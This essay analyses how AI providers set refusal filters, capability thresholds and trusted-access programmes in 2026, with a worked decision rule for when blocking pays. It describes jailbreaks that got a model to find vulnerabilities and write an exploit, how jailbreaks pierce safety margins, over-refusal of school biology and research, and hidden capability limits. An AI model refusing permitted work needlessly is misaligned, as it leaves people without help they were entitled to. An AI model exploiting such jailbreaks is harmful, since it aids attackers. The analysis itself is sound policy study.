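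A researcher who answered the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever described a similar experience in biology. ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help with choosing viral sequences for the vaccine. DeepSeek, another Chinese model, gave substantially more help, and the researcher used it to design the vaccine components. This is one person's description of a few conversations, and the refusals may not have been mistakes, since Lassa is a dangerous virus and a cautious provider might block such work on purpose. Still, the account suggests that researchers studying diseases that mostly affect poor countries may encounter these filters more often than most researchers, because some of those diseases are caused by pathogens on the restricted lists.

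Refusals can also burden people who only want to study the model. When a classifier flagged a prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place, and the tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had been testing, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

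The clearest evidence of what professional biologists lost comes from the provider, Anthropic. While announcing a much narrower biology filter in August 2026, it acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The company also says the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Biologists still had Opus 5, the fallback, and everything else they had used before June, so they lost the difference between the two models. That difference may be close to nothing for a literature summary, but it could be most of the value for a difficult design problem.

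This evidence amounts to a few cases and one admission. The surveys of charities' trouble with banks had serious flaws, but they did ask charities what they had given up. Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of scientists or security staff.

### When blocking pays

Even a complete tally of lost work would not show that providers refuse too much, because some of that loss is the price of stopping dangerous requests. A simple rule from decision theory shows how to weigh the two. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm that results if the provider answers a harmful request, and B the benefit lost if it refuses a legitimate one. Answering then has an expected cost of p × H, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is the better choice when

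p × H > (1 − p) × B,

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + H).

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 1 and H is 10,000. The cut-off is then 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. A provider that cared equally about everyone affected should refuse a request even if it were 99.98% sure that the user was honest.

With stakes this uneven, a filter can be worth having even if most of its blocks are mistakes. If it blocks 1,000 legitimate requests and 9 harmful ones, the mistakes do 1,000 units of harm and the correct blocks prevent 90,000. But the result depends heavily on H. If H is 100, the same filter does more harm than it prevents, and the cut-off rises to about 1%. Nobody can observe H for virology or toxin research, and reasonable people could differ by a factor of a thousand. Much of the argument between biologists and AI companies is probably about this number, even when both sides say it is about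 the quality of the classifier.

B and H also depend on how much help a user can still get after a block. Suppose the fallback model gives an honest biologist 80% of the value of the stronger one. B is then only 0.2, and the cut-off falls to about 1 in 50,000, which justifies far more blocking. But if the fallback also gives an attacker 80% of the help, H shrinks in the same proportion and the cut-off returns to its original level. Fallback supports a wide safety margin only if the weaker model preserves more of the honest user's benefit than of the attacker's. Anthropic says Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could, but it has published no figures comparing that loss with the honest user's.

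The rule also assumes that a block prevents the harm. If an attacker can reword the request or take it to another company's model, blocking prevents only part of H. In one test of AI agents, even the strictest system let through over a third of the biology tasks that concealed a hazard. If blocking prevents only a tenth of H, the cut-off in the example rises to about 1 in 1,000, so the provider should let more requests through.

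In practice p is nearly as hard to know as H. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed while still uncertain about their aims. One of them had asked in May for help with a grant application to experiment on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Thousands of honest virologists could have made the same request. But Anthropic also said that the scientists had evaded its controls on users from blocked regions and disguised the purpose of their research, which surely raised p far above the cut-off for any plausible H. Anthropic learned this from the users' conduct, which a filter that checks one prompt at a time mostly cannot detect. Wrongly closing an account also does more harm than wrongly blocking a request, because the user loses all of their work with the model.

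### Whose losses the provider counts

A provider bears only part of the lost benefit (B) and part of the harm (H). If a refusal delays a vaccine, the provider loses some subscription revenue and patients lose the rest of the benefit. Suppose H is 10,000 times B, and the provider bears 10% of B and 50% of H. Its own cut-off is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 5,000), or 1 in 50,001, about five times stricter than the cut-off that would be best for everyone.

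The difference matters when blocking a type of request would benefit the provider but leave society worse off. If 1 in 20,000 requests of some type is harmful, a block would turn away 19,999 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stopped. Society would bear a cost of about 20,000 to prevent a harm of 10,000. The provider would lose only about 2,000 and avoid a loss of 5,000, so it blocks.

The shares can also push the other way, as the last row of the table shows.

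| Who bears the consequences | Share of B | Share of H | Blocks when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected, taken together | 100% | 100% | 1 in 10,001 |
| A provider more exposed to harm than to lost benefit | 10% | 50% | 1 in 50,001 |
| A provider equally exposed to both | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10,001 |
| A provider that bears little of the harm | 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,001 |

When H is much larger than B, only the ratio of the two shares matters. A provider that bears 1% of the harm refuses only when a request is at least ten times as likely to be harmful as the best cut-off requires, so it blocks too little. Developers of open-weight models may be in this position, since they usually can't see who is using their models or for what. In one benchmark, three such models answered nearly every plainly harmful biology request. Weak incentives would explain that result, but so would less effort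 or skill in safety training.

The percentages are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Kireyev's results suggest that some of the harm from refusing falls on the provider, because some users leave. Complaints from influential users can quickly increase the provider's share. In June, Anthropic placed hidden limits on help with AI research. By its own estimate, they would have affected only about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune reported, but the company made them visible after AI researchers protested. Biologists, who had lost far more, waited about two months for a narrower filter. The two changes aren't equivalent, though, because telling users about a limit gives up much less protection than removing one.

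A company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, so they would bear only part of the loss from an extreme harm. Anthropic, for example, was planning to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. If misuse of its model led to a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, its owners could bear at most a tenth of the loss. A purely profit-seeking provider would therefore be strictest about medium-sized harms, such as an embarrassing hack that customers and regulators trace back to it, and too lax about catastrophes.

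Anthropic has behaved differently. It blocked biology more broadly than almost anything else, citing the possibility of catastrophe. That would make sense if its managers care about H beyond what it would cost the company, or if they expect governments to punish a near miss in biology very severely.

Anthropic also offers an argument that doesn't depend on the size of H. The company says the alternative to a very broad biology filter was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built a better one. If so, biologists lost nothing from the block in that period, because they would not have had the model anyway, and everyone else got it sooner. The argument is a good one for the launch but weakens over time, and it doesn't cover a filter that a company keeps after it could have built a more precise one. It also relies on Anthropic's word that it would have delayed the release.

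### Why a bank would refuse a charity

The same rule explains much of the banks' behaviour towards charities. Take a $50,000 transfer for a field kitchen, like the one that Standard Chartered refused to send for Christian Aid in 2015. Suppose that the meals are worth $50,000 and that the money would do $500,000 of damage in the hands of an armed group. For everyone's benefit, the transfer should go ahead unless the chance of diversion exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. But a bank that earns a $50 fee and expects a $1 million penalty if the money is diverted has a cut-off of 1 in 20,001. These numbers are also invented, but the bank's cut-off would be too low even if they were somewhat different, because the fee is tiny beside the value of the aid and the penalty can exceed the damage done by a single payment.

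A bank's third option is to investigate the charity. If the check costs more than the fee, the bank loses money even when the charity is blameless, so it will turn the charity away however low the probability of wrongdoing, p, is. De-risking saves the bank from having to estimate p. This helps explain why so many charities had the same banking problems after humanitarian exemptions were introduced, since an exemption reduces the penalty without lowering the cost of the check.

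AI companies face the same calculation on a smaller scale. A single answer usually earns far less than a few minutes of a human reviewer's time costs, so a company can afford only to check requests by machine, or to check a user once and spread the cost over that user's later requests. Until the summer of 2026, though, AI companies mostly decided for themselves how much harm to fear.

### The June 2026 suspension

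Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both and ordered Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees. Until then, American export controls on AI had mainly applied to chips and other hardware.

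The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking by location would not have been enough, because the order covered a German engineer in Seattle but not an American in Berlin. So the company suspended both models for everyone.

Here p was the chance that an unidentified user was a foreign national, which was high for a model sold worldwide. Anthropic said Fable 5 was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If even a tenth of them were foreign nationals, keeping it running would have meant tens of millions of breaches. Under the blocking rule, a total suspension made sense for Anthropic at almost any level of penalty. A nationality check would have changed that, but Anthropic had none ready and the order left no time to build one.

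The government's order used nationality as a proxy for danger, so the suspension cut off many foreign users who had no intention of attacking anyone. Anthropic then suspended all users in order to exclude foreign nationals, which also cut off Americans whom the order did not cover. Unlike an ordinary classifier block, this second step was plainly overcompliance, though it is hard to see what else the company could have done that day.

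The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no extra help. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could repeat the test.

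Anthropic had already refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a supply-chain blacklist. The order may therefore reflect this dispute as well as an assessment of risk.

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, after an absence of nearly three weeks. It returned with a new Anthropic classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

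From Anthropic's side, this trade made sense. By its account, the Amazon prompts had reached only into the safety margin and unlocked routine defensive work, yet it lost its two newest models in every market as a result, months before it hoped to sell shares. A provider that expects such a reaction to a nearly harmless bypass will act as if it bore more than 100% of H, so programmers who use its models will get more refusals. Anthropic later loosened its cyber filter. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newest safeguards wrongly block 60% fewer requests, partly because that model may now look for software vulnerabilities, which is much of what the June bypass had unlocked.

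## How are risk thresholds set, and what happens when they move?

What a user can get from an AI model depends on a capability threshold and a classifier boundary. The capability threshold determines how strong the safeguards for the whole model must be, while the classifier boundary determines which individual requests a safety classifier blocks. Either can move without the other. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tightened the classifier boundary for its Fable models once and loosened it twice, although none of those models had reached the company's next biology threshold.

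### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model with Critical-level hacking skills could do damage without a malicious user, by taking actions nobody authorised.

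OpenAI rates models separately for each kind of danger. In cybersecurity, it first treated a model as High in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rating. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the first to be rated Critical. A model qualifies as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help. It also qualifies if, given a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

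OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and confirmed the rating on 1 September after more tests. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

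OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The trained model refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, OpenAI gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. It expected and accepted some over-refusal as a result of the rating, warning that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

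OpenAI's model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that seem risky, so two people can send the same prompt and get different answers. This is sensible if the account's history raises the chance of misuse. But a security defender whose ordinary work looks like hacking could be flagged for it and then refused more often.

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy and, for cybersecurity, in a separate compliance framework. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not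 CB-2. In cybersecurity it put the model in the lower of its risk categories, though it called the model's cyber abilities the strongest of any it had released. These categories don't correspond to OpenAI's High and Critical, so the labels can't be used to rank the two companies' models.

CB-2 is hard to test for. To assess Mythos 5.2, the November successor, Anthropic gave teams of specialists difficult research problems. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but complained, fairly, that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed its mind. OpenAI's Critical level describes feats that a model either performs in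 a test or doesn't, although words such as "many" leave some room for judgement. Deciding whether a model can replace a rare expert depends much more on opinion, and outsiders would find it hard to notice if Anthropic's standard drifted.

### The classifier boundary

A company can use a capability rating to decide whether it needs strong safeguards, but not to decide which requests to block. The second decision is hard mostly because malicious requests are rare. In an example with invented numbers, a provider receives a million biology requests, of which ten are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. On average, it blocks 9.9 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about one block in a thousand is correct.

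In general, if m is the malicious share of requests, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, then the proportion of blocks that are correct is

s × m / (s × m + f × (1 − m)).

Raising s from 99% to 100% hardly changes the result, because there are only ten malicious requests to catch. To make even half the blocks correct, the provider would have to cut f from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. Under the blocking rule, the filter may still be worthwhile if a single malicious request could do enough harm.

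A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the provider chooses the score above which it blocks. Raising that cut-off might reduce wrongful blocks by 85%, to 1,500 per million requests, while the share of malicious requests caught falls from 99% to 90%. Honest users would see a great improvement, but probably nobody would notice that missed malicious requests had risen tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per million requests. The change is a good one only if a missed malicious request does less than about 9,400 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

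The provider could also train a better classifier, which might reduce wrongful blocks without missing more malicious requests. Or it could change its rules to allow requests it used to block on purpose. The provider could announce that it blocks less after any of these changes, so people can't tell from the announcement alone whether the public is less safe.

A safety margin compensates for an imprecise classifier, and it can also limit what jailbreaks unlock. Anthropic explains that many jailbreaks are narrow, so they get the model to do only one particular thing it would normally block. If the boundary lies well inside harmless territory, a narrow jailbreak may only unlock more harmless material. A worse jailbreak gets through the margin to a specific dangerous task, and the worst, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks. Even a classifier that sorted ordinary requests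 perfectly might therefore need some margin against people who try to fool it.

### Fable 5 at launch

Claude Fable 5 had a much larger safety margin than any earlier Claude model when Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026. Earlier filters covered a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The new filters sent most biology and chemistry requests, and many cybersecurity requests, to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. They also covered suspected distillation, using a model's answers to train a competing one.

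Anthropic gave two reasons for the wider biology filter. First, it was concerned that well-resourced malicious actors might use the model for highly risky research without asking an obvious question about weapons. Second, the model was better at real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same ability could be used to design a more effective treatment or a more dangerous virus.

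The launch announcement acknowledged that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and reported that they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so a biologist could have triggered the filter every day without changing that figure much.

A small independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how broad the filter was. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam set, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

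| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics (15 each) | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about which senses detect chemicals. The test used only the first 15 questions in each subject's list, so the gap between school biology and virology could be chance. The main finding doesn't depend on that gap. The filter blocked every school biology question in the test, which means it was reacting to the subject, roughly as Anthropic had said it would. The blocked questions also returned an error message rather than an answer from Opus 4.8.

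People sympathetic to Anthropic also complained. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined the company the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found it annoying that Fable would not discuss its own safety document. He still defended the launch, because users were sent back to Opus in only 5% of cases and the realistic alternative was having only Opus. That is right for most users, but a biologist got Opus for nearly everything and would have lost almost nothing if Anthropic had waited.

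### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research drew much angrier complaints. Goldman (2026) quotes several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, said he was appalled to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, pointed out that people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help with the AI part of their work.

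Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, a day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the visible version. In a revised system card for the model, Anthropic no longer treated these limits as different in nature from its other safeguards.

These limits are harder to justify by a capability threshold than the biology filter is. Three months later, Anthropic's next system card still rated the risk from automated AI research as low. The limits would also have slowed Anthropic's competitors, and Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, accused the company of reserving its best model for its own research. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. Both explanations could be true, which is a good reason to keep such limits visible, so that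 users can at least report a block that seems to protect a company's market position rather than the public.

### Tighter, then looser

The boundary first changed when Fable 5 returned from the June suspension with a stricter cyber classifier, which wrongly blocked more routine coding. According to Anthropic, government testers tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, programmers faced more wrongful blocks for a rather small gain in security.

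Anthropic also proposed a common way to score jailbreaks, because companies and governments had no agreed standard for when one was serious enough to act on. The draft, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
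- how easily other people could find it

The June technique would probably have scored low on the first of these, since weaker models could do the same things. A standard like this might spare users some sudden restrictions. But the company that built the model would benefit from a low score, so it matters who does the scoring.

Anthropic changed its biology filter on 7 August. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask about symptoms, lab results and classroom biology, and doctors got more help with clinical questions. Blocked biology requests now went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so users probably lost less when a request was blocked.

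Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with looser cyber rules. The model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and scanning compiled programs still go to an Opus model. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code than with the "previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably means the stricter June classifier. The system card also reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, so the new safeguards more than undid the June change. They were still more likely to block a request than those on Opus 5.

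### What the percentages leave out

Anthropic's two announcements use the 85% figure for different things. In August it was the fall in all biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products, and in September it was the fall in blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Either way, it is not a good measure of the effect on professional biologists, whose requests Anthropic continued to block. A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many blocks remain. If the filter stopped every school biology question at launch, as it did in the independent test, an 85% cut would still leave about one in seven blocked.

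The meaning of "false positive" also changed. The August announcement used the term for harmless requests that fall inside the safety margin. The September system card defined it as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block", which seems to exclude requests inside the margin, since Anthropic blocks those on purpose. Under this narrower definition, a provider could widen its margin and still report fewer false positives. The system card reports both a wider margin and fewer false positives for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Even so, the drop in interventions suggests that programmers benefited.

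The most important omission is whether more harmful requests got through. The announcements are much more precise about honest users than about attackers.

| Change in 2026 | Reported effect on legitimate users | Reported effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifier, 30 June | More blocks in routine coding (no figure) | Known technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| Biology classifier, 7 August | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research |
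| Fable 5.1 cyber rules, 1 September | About 60% fewer interventions per session | No evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity |

Anthropic gave a figure for the misuse it stopped when it tightened a filter, and for the users it helped when it loosened one. The word "generally" in the August announcement could mean that the classifier catches 99% or 90% of harmful requests. In the earlier example, it would miss 0.1 harmful requests per million at 99% and 1 per million at 90%.

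For biology, the increase in missed harmful requests was probably small. Anthropic mainly stopped blocking questions about health and schoolwork, which would be of little use to a weapon-maker, and kept blocking dual-use research. But the margin of blocked harmless questions also protects against jailbreaks. With a narrower margin, a jailbreak that used to unlock only a harmless question may now get somewhat closer to the dangerous material.

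The cyber change raises a different problem, because Anthropic changed the rule as well as the classifier. Finding flaws is now allowed, so an attacker's request to find one in someone else's software with Fable 5.1 no longer counts as a miss if it gets through. The number of misses could therefore stay the same while the harm rises. Defenders can also find and fix flaws sooner, and Anthropic may well be right that they gain more than attackers do, but counting blocked requests cannot show whether they do.

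The filters may also matter more than before. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, and found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted users' unverifiable claims to have permission somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. These tests covered many subjects besides biology and hacking, so they don't show that Fable 5.1 is more dangerous in either field. But they do mean that the model may be less likely to refuse a request that gets past the classifier.

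Missed requests are also hard to count. If ten requests in a million are malicious, a random sample of 10,000 will usually contain none. Companies therefore test their filters with harmful prompts they have written or commissioned, but real attackers may word theirs differently. Even a test with realistic prompts can be too small to reveal a large change. If a classifier's catch rate falls from 99% to 98%, it misses twice as many harmful requests, but in a test with 300 harmful prompts it would miss about six instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

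Stored conversations would help because investigators can review them after discovering an attack. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said it would keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to reduce false positives. Businesses complained about the loss of privacy. From September, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no retention until Anthropic finished a system that stores the data on the customer's own servers. The exemption benefits customers such as hospitals and banks, but it probably leaves Anthropic with less evidence about what its filters miss.

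OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. That is the right comparison, but the overview doesn't give the rates of unsafe responses and mistaken refusals. The most useful disclosure would be both rates for each model, measured on the same prompts and listed separately by subject.

Providers have little commercial reason to publish that. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. Customers complain about wrongful blocks within hours, but missed misuse may produce no complaint until something goes badly wrong.

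### The November pause

Anthropic kept the same design for its next release, on 9 November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets Fable 5.2 with strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes.

Three weeks later the company announced that it had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the pause would last until the company could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported the pause on 30 November.

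In June Anthropic had solved a similar problem with a very wide margin, and Amodei's explanation doesn't make clear why the company didn't do that again. A wider margin may not have helped enough, because it stops requests that look slightly suspicious but does much less against a universal jailbreak or a dangerous task disguised as ordinary work. Or Anthropic may no longer have wanted to wrongly block its customers so often. The reference to what "more capable models require" fits the first explanation better.

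The pause also makes Anthropic's main defence of the June filter more believable. Anthropic said that without the filter it would have held Fable 5 back, and at the time outsiders had to take its word for this. It has since held models back because its classifiers weren't good enough. However, the June filter mostly affected biologists and security staff, whereas a pause keeps the new model from everyone, including people who would never have come near the boundary. They can still use Fable 5.2, so they lose only the improvement over it.

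The pause is to last until the classifiers meet a standard that Anthropic sets for itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. Anthropic has already given some evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Johnson lists SecureBio, the organisation behind the BioTIER benchmark, among them. With that access, SecureBio could test the current classifiers and their replacements on the same prompts and publish how many harmful requests each misses.

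## How do trusted-access programmes decide whom to admit?

Trusted-access programmes mostly judge applicants by who they are, whom they work for and how well they protect their accounts. Large security companies and research institutions can usually document all of this. A freelance tester, a new biotech company or a researcher abroad may be just as honest but have less documentation.

### Exemptions by arrangement

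In 2025 Anthropic described exemptions from its biology safeguards for customers whom its staff had vetted manually. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, and it has a similar arrangement for "select institutions". These must already have service agreements with the company, so a biologist whose employer has none can't use this route. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, an institution asks its account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers its biosafety, its security and the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block anything associated with weapons.

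Case-by-case exemptions continued into 2026. When Anthropic offered grants for research on rare diseases that summer, it told applicants that projects likely to run into its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". Such an exemption is effectively a specific licence. Its advantage is that someone has read the research plan and knows what the scientist wants to do. But each project takes up a reviewer's time, so a company with hundreds of millions of users can't assess many of them this way.

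### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began admitting more security workers in early 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported in April that the company planned to expand its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. At the time, only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model for security work.

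OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access that existed in May. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. A smaller group that passed stronger checks got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and for red teaming, in which a team plays the attacker.

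OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, the standard model refused or offered a harmless substitute, such as a tool that checks whether a site runs the affected version. For an approved user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for doing that and tested it on a local server.

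OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much better at hacking. Approval therefore gave people mainly permission rather than extra ability. Even at the approved levels, OpenAI still blocked stealing passwords, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems.

Individuals and organisations could apply. OpenAI says on a help page that it may ask about an applicant's identity, security experience and planned work. It also considers whether the applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a large contract does not guarantee access to the most permissive model. From June, individuals with that access had to use a phishing-resistant login, which a fake website can't capture. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system was phishing-resistant.

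Approved users who are blocked by mistake can send OpenAI's support staff the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. The help page doesn't give a target time for decisions or describe an appeal for rejected applicants.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In October 2026, Anthropic divided its programme for security workers, which originally had a single level of access, into three tiers. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules in unusual detail. All three tiers now include Mythos 5.2, the version of Anthropic's newest model with fewer safeguards.

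| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
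| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

An individual who wants Defense Access needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must confirm that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let software connect to Claude) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting long-lived keys.

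Red Team Access requires more protection, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Applicants must also show that they do red-team work. A company's own red team needs evidence of an established security programme, such as an independent certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of its skill.

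A well-known outside testing firm needs only one item from a short list that includes a recognised testing accreditation and recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with none of these must provide four things: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and a client reference or similar document from the past year. This makes some sense, since an accreditation body has already checked the larger firm, but it leaves the firms with the fewest staff with the most paperwork. Accepting credit for finding a vulnerability helps, because even a tiny company can earn it.

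Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have authority to test the systems in question and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most of the grid's defenders can do their work with Defense Access.

Even for approved users, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also warns them that some legitimate requests may still be blocked. Every administrator of an organisation's Claude Console account, which is for software developers, counts towards the limit of 75 or 25. If the organisation exceeds its limit, all its Console workspaces lose access until it is back within it. A consultancy with 300 testers could therefore give Red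 Team Access to at most 75 of them.

### Serving customers

Approval normally covers only an organisation's own code and systems. A security company that wants to use Claude for its customers must submit a separate application for each service or product. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the company's staff operate the model and the customer sees only finished work that staff have reviewed. It also accepts applications for defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

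Without these limits, an approved company could resell access to anyone. But the limits also affect organisations that will never apply. A small clinic, for example, has no security team and probably depends on an outside company to protect its records. Whether the clinic benefits from the programme depends less on the rules for applicants than on whether Anthropic approves that company's service. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. OpenAI has a stricter rule, according to its help page. Approved users can't extend trusted access to customers or customer-facing products at all, although they may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission.

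### Reasons for rejection, and what to do about it

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), also from October, listed five factors that might keep an organisation out:

- its main business is not defensive
- Anthropic can't confirm who it is and what it does
- its legal environment creates a risk that someone will divert the capabilities or force it to hand over access
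- it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers
- it does not meet the requirements of the tier it applied for

Under the third factor, an honest company may be rejected because of what its government could make it do. The fourth is more surprising, since the US government helps decide who gets into the top tier. It isn't a complete ban, as the current rules have a route for government red teams. Anthropic seems concerned that such customers could pass the tools on or use them for something else.

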